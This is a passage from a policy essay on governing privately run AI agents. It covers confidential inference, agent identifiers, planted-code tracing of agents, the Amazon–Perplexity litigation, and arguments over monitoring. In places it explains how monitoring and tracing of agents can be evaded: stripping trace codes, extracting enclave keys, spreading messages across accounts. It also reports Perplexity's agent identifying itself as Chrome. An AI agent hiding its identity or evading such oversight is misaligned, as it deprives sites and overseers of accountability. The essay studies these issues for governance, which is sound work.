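Apple announced the best-known service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It handles requests too demanding for the model on an iPhone or Mac. According to a statement quoted by Gruber (2024), Apple left out the remote-access tools engineers normally use to repair servers, so its staff can't use them to get at users' data. Apple also promised to publish the software image of every version it runs, and Willison (2024) considered this openness to outside checks the most impressive part of the design. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) judged the design far better than many others, but noted that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing only if it doesn't train models on the data.

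Maple offers something similar for open-weight models. *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Lee, 2026) recommends Maple's $20-a-month plan, which includes a desktop agent and models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The price is close to the value Zou's respondents put on privacy and freedom from advertising, and far below the monthly cost of the $6,000 laptop.

Users still have to trust somebody. Cohere's *Security Model* lists the chip makers, the service that checks attestations and the process that builds the software as things users must trust, but not Cohere itself or the cloud company. Apple designs the chips, the servers and the phone that checks them, so trust rests on one company. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open alternative that runs on ordinary Intel and NVIDIA hardware and spreads that trust among parties users can check independently.

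Attackers can also break the hardware's protection. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract an enclave's secret keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. A hosting company has that access to its own servers, so confidential inference protects people better against a curious employee or a court order for stored chats than against a host determined to read their data. It also protects only the data the model processes, so the bakery still sees the order.

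An operator that can't read its users' conversations can't check them for misuse. Maple offers a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with the cyber safeguards removed and accepts Bitcoin, so a careful customer can use it without giving a name. Lee used the service to look for public websites that display a leaked database of about 41,000 employees of the US Department of Homeland Security. A journalist investigating the department has good reason to run this search and keep it private, but someone who wanted to harass its staff could type the same request, and Maple couldn't tell the two apart.

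A customer of a confidential service can be harder to monitor than someone who runs OpenClaw at home with Claude, even though the customer owns none of the agent and the home user owns most of it. Counting local models will therefore miss part of the activity that providers can no longer observe.

Operators could run a misuse filter inside the enclave. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that people may not have to choose between verification and privacy. Users could inspect the filter's code and confirm that it reports only what the operator says it does. The filter would work against a request for a known weapon, but it would do less against fraud that shows up only across many accounts, like the fake dating personas. Customers who dislike the filter could also switch to a host without one.

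### Watching agents where they act

Since nobody can reliably monitor the model, researchers have proposed monitoring the places where an agent affects other people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers three measures. An identifier would show a website or a person that they were dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring would flag problems as they happened, and activity logs would help investigators afterwards.

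All three are easiest for a company that hosts agents. For agents that people run themselves, Chan and colleagues suggested relying on cloud companies and the services agents use. A cloud company could notice a customer running thousands of agents and ask what precautions the customer took. That wouldn't detect a single agent on a Mac Mini, but a bank or laboratory supplier could refuse any agent without an identifier, wherever it ran.

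*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, compares linking an agent to a person with putting a license plate on a car. Everyone can see the plate, but only authorized people can look up the driver. An intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only when the law requires it, as internet providers do now. The paper also proposes separate channels for agents, which a service could close during an attack without locking out people.

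Companies have begun to build identifiers from digital signatures. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address. The agent signs each web request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. OpenAI's hosted agent signs its requests this way. A signature proves that the request came from whoever holds the secret key, but the agent could still be dishonest or hijacked.

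People who run their own agents could publish keys too, but a website that recognizes OpenAI's key wouldn't recognize one that an individual made yesterday. People who run their own mail servers have the same problem. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest an equivalent of Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates, so that people wouldn't need a big company to vouch for them. Certificates can also mislead. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite research that found that websites whose privacy practices were certified by the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

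Investigators might be able to trace an agent that has no identifier. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorized body plant a distinctive code, such as "RMA-7T4Q19", in a message or page the agent will read. The agent's software passes the text to its model, so the model's provider can search its logs from those few minutes for the code and find the account. If the owner's software removes odd codes, investigators can instead vary things the agent needs to do its job, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. Chocron and colleagues report nearly perfect detection when the owner isn't trying to hide.

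The method fails if the provider keeps no logs, and Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose owners run the model themselves. Confidential inference would also defeat it, unless the enclave kept searchable records. The method could also unmask people who have done nothing wrong. For example, a government could plant a code on an opposition website and ask providers whose agents had read it. Chocron and colleagues would require requests to be authenticated and have a legitimate basis, but that offers little protection where the authorities are the danger.

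### Can a website turn away a user's agent?

Websites that monitor agents gain power over them, and Amazon and Perplexity have been fighting over that power since 2025. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's agent, Comet, had identified itself as Google Chrome, and said it requires agents to act openly in its store. Amazon sued the following month. On March 9, 2026, a federal district court temporarily barred Comet from customers' Amazon accounts because it thought Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

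The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on August 4. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, and the court read that word to mean a person. It considered Comet's agent a tool, "however advanced", according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The court held that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser contacted Amazon and Perplexity's servers never did. The claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

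The ruling is only a narrow victory for agents. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that it concerns a temporary ban and two anti-hacking laws, and leaves Amazon free to sue over its terms of service. A court might rule differently on an agent that has more autonomy or contacts the website from its maker's servers.

That last distinction favors agents that run on their users' computers. OpenClaw's maintainers have even less contact with Amazon than Perplexity does, since they receive no screenshots. But if the user is the one who accesses the site, Amazon may also hold the user responsible. Owners whose agents break Amazon's terms could lose their accounts, and they have no company like Perplexity to fight for them in court.

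On September 10 the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint, which accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The complaint now relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, saying that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' passwords. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see the passwords.

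For now, Amazon can block agents technically, but it can't count on anti-hacking law to punish the company behind an agent that gets through on the user's own computer. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's wish not to take part. Perplexity compares its agent to a browser that fills in the customer's address. The delivery app comparison fits a company that resells Amazon's goods to the public better than it fits a customer's own software using that customer's account.

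The dispute also explains why owners might resist identifiers. If agents identify themselves, Amazon can investigate a fraud, but it can also block every agent that might find a cheaper seller. People will have more reason to accept identifiers if the law also stops websites from using them to shut out competitors, as Kapoor and colleagues proposed.

### The law on private use

No general law in the European Union or the United States requires people to report what their own agents do. The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, but it exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. Someone whose agent orders a birthday cake has no duties under these rules. If the same agent answered customers for the owner's small business, the owner would be a deployer, though most of a deployer's duties apply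 only to high-risk uses such as hiring.

The Act also exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, engage in a prohibited practice or fall under its transparency rules. Developers who release a general-purpose model with its weights under a free license can skip some technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must provide that documentation if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. None of these rules lets anyone see what people do with a downloaded copy.

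The Act's transparency rules require developers to design systems so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. But the owner of an agent built on open-source software can delete any such notice. California's bot law applies to whoever uses a bot, so it covers agents that people run themselves without requiring anyone to monitor them. It forbids using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

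Cloud companies could identify some agents' owners by checking who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such a rule would reveal little about an American who rents a small server to run one agent, and it wouldn't cover agents that people run on their own computers at home.

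China goes further in identifying people by requiring its cloud companies to verify customers' real identities, so people who used the one-click versions of OpenClaw did so under their own names. In March 2026 the authorities also moved to keep OpenClaw off office computers in government agencies and state-run companies, citing security. Neither measure shows what an agent does on a computer at home.

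### Should anyone be watching?

People who want more monitoring argue that little is known about how local models are misused. Providers have reported almost no misuse, which could mean that it is rare or that nobody can see it. A government that can't tell which will struggle to choose sensible rules. Some harms may also be invisible in any single case. Chan, Ezell and colleagues point out that if thousands of agents that screen job applicants share a bias, it may show up only when someone compares many companies.

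Agents also weaken ordinary accountability. A con artist used to have to write every message, but an agent can run hundreds of romance scams at once, with each victim seeing only one. Employers supervise staff and shareholders audit managers, so it would be odd to exempt software that acts for people much faster from oversight. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that if nobody can see how agents behave, consumers are unlikely to trust them with important tasks and policymakers will lack assurance that they are safe. Even an honest owner's agent can get stuck and flood a small website with requests, and the site's operator won't know whom to ask to stop it.

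Opponents of monitoring reply that watching an agent means watching its owner. An agent's logs can reveal more about someone's life than a phone tap. Nobody asks people to report what they write in a word processor or calculate in a spreadsheet, even though fraudsters use both. Chan, Ezell and colleagues, who favor more visibility, acknowledge that a few cloud companies dominate the market and that monitoring their users would amount to monitoring much of society.

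Anonymity also protects people who challenge the powerful. Whitt hopes that personal agents will let ordinary people question and contest decisions that companies and governments make about them with AI. An agent can't do this well if those institutions can demand its owner's name and a record of everything it has done. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* called the Amazon ruling "a win for user control" and for independent journalism and research. The institute had argued in court against Amazon's reading of the law.

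Monitoring would also burden people who do nothing wrong the most, because a criminal with a local model can delete whatever reporting tool the law requires. I think this makes monitoring private conversations with a model unjustified, since it would certainly reduce privacy for a doubtful gain in safety. The objection is weaker for identifying agents that contact other people, because many of the harms they cause will be accidents, and most owners who cause accidents have no reason to hide.

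### Reports and liability without surveillance

Chan, Wei and colleagues accept that no intermediary can monitor a locally run agent, and suggest collecting reports from the people and agents that deal with it. A bakery could report 300 fake orders without knowing who sent them, and a public body could add up such reports to see whether the problem was growing. Somebody would have to filter out false reports, which agents can write in bulk. Victims often won't know that an agent was involved, so the totals would be more useful if agents had to disclose that they are agents.

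Making owners pay for harm requires finding them. Suppose a neglected agent has a 2% chance each year of costing a stranger $5,000, an expected loss of $100. The 15 minutes of monthly upkeep suggested earlier costs the owner $60 a year. If upkeep would prevent the loss and owners always had to cover the damage, they would do the upkeep to save money. But if victims can trace only one agent in ten, the owner's expected bill falls to $10, and neglect is cheaper. Tracing seven in ten would raise the bill to $70, making upkeep cheaper again.

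The law could raise that share without letting anyone watch private activity in real time. Owners could keep their agent's logs at home and hand over the relevant part only in a dispute, as drivers do with dashcam footage. OpenClaw already saves transcripts. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that courts or regulators could treat owners more leniently if they had followed a visibility standard, as American regulators already do for some health-privacy violations. An owner could still delete an unfavorable log, but a court could count its absence against them.

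Some remedies work even if nobody finds an agent's owner. A bank can reverse a fraudulent payment, and a messaging service can withdraw messages that carry malicious instructions. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that easy reversals could make owners careless, since someone else would bear the consequences of their agents' mistakes.

Websites and phone companies could also ask for a registered identifier only when an agent does something that could hurt many people or cost a lot of money. An agent could buy a cake and text 12 relatives without an identifier, but would need one to text 4,000 strangers. A fraudster could spread the texts over hundreds of accounts to stay below the limit, so phone companies would still need to look for the same message coming from many numbers, as they do with spam that people send.
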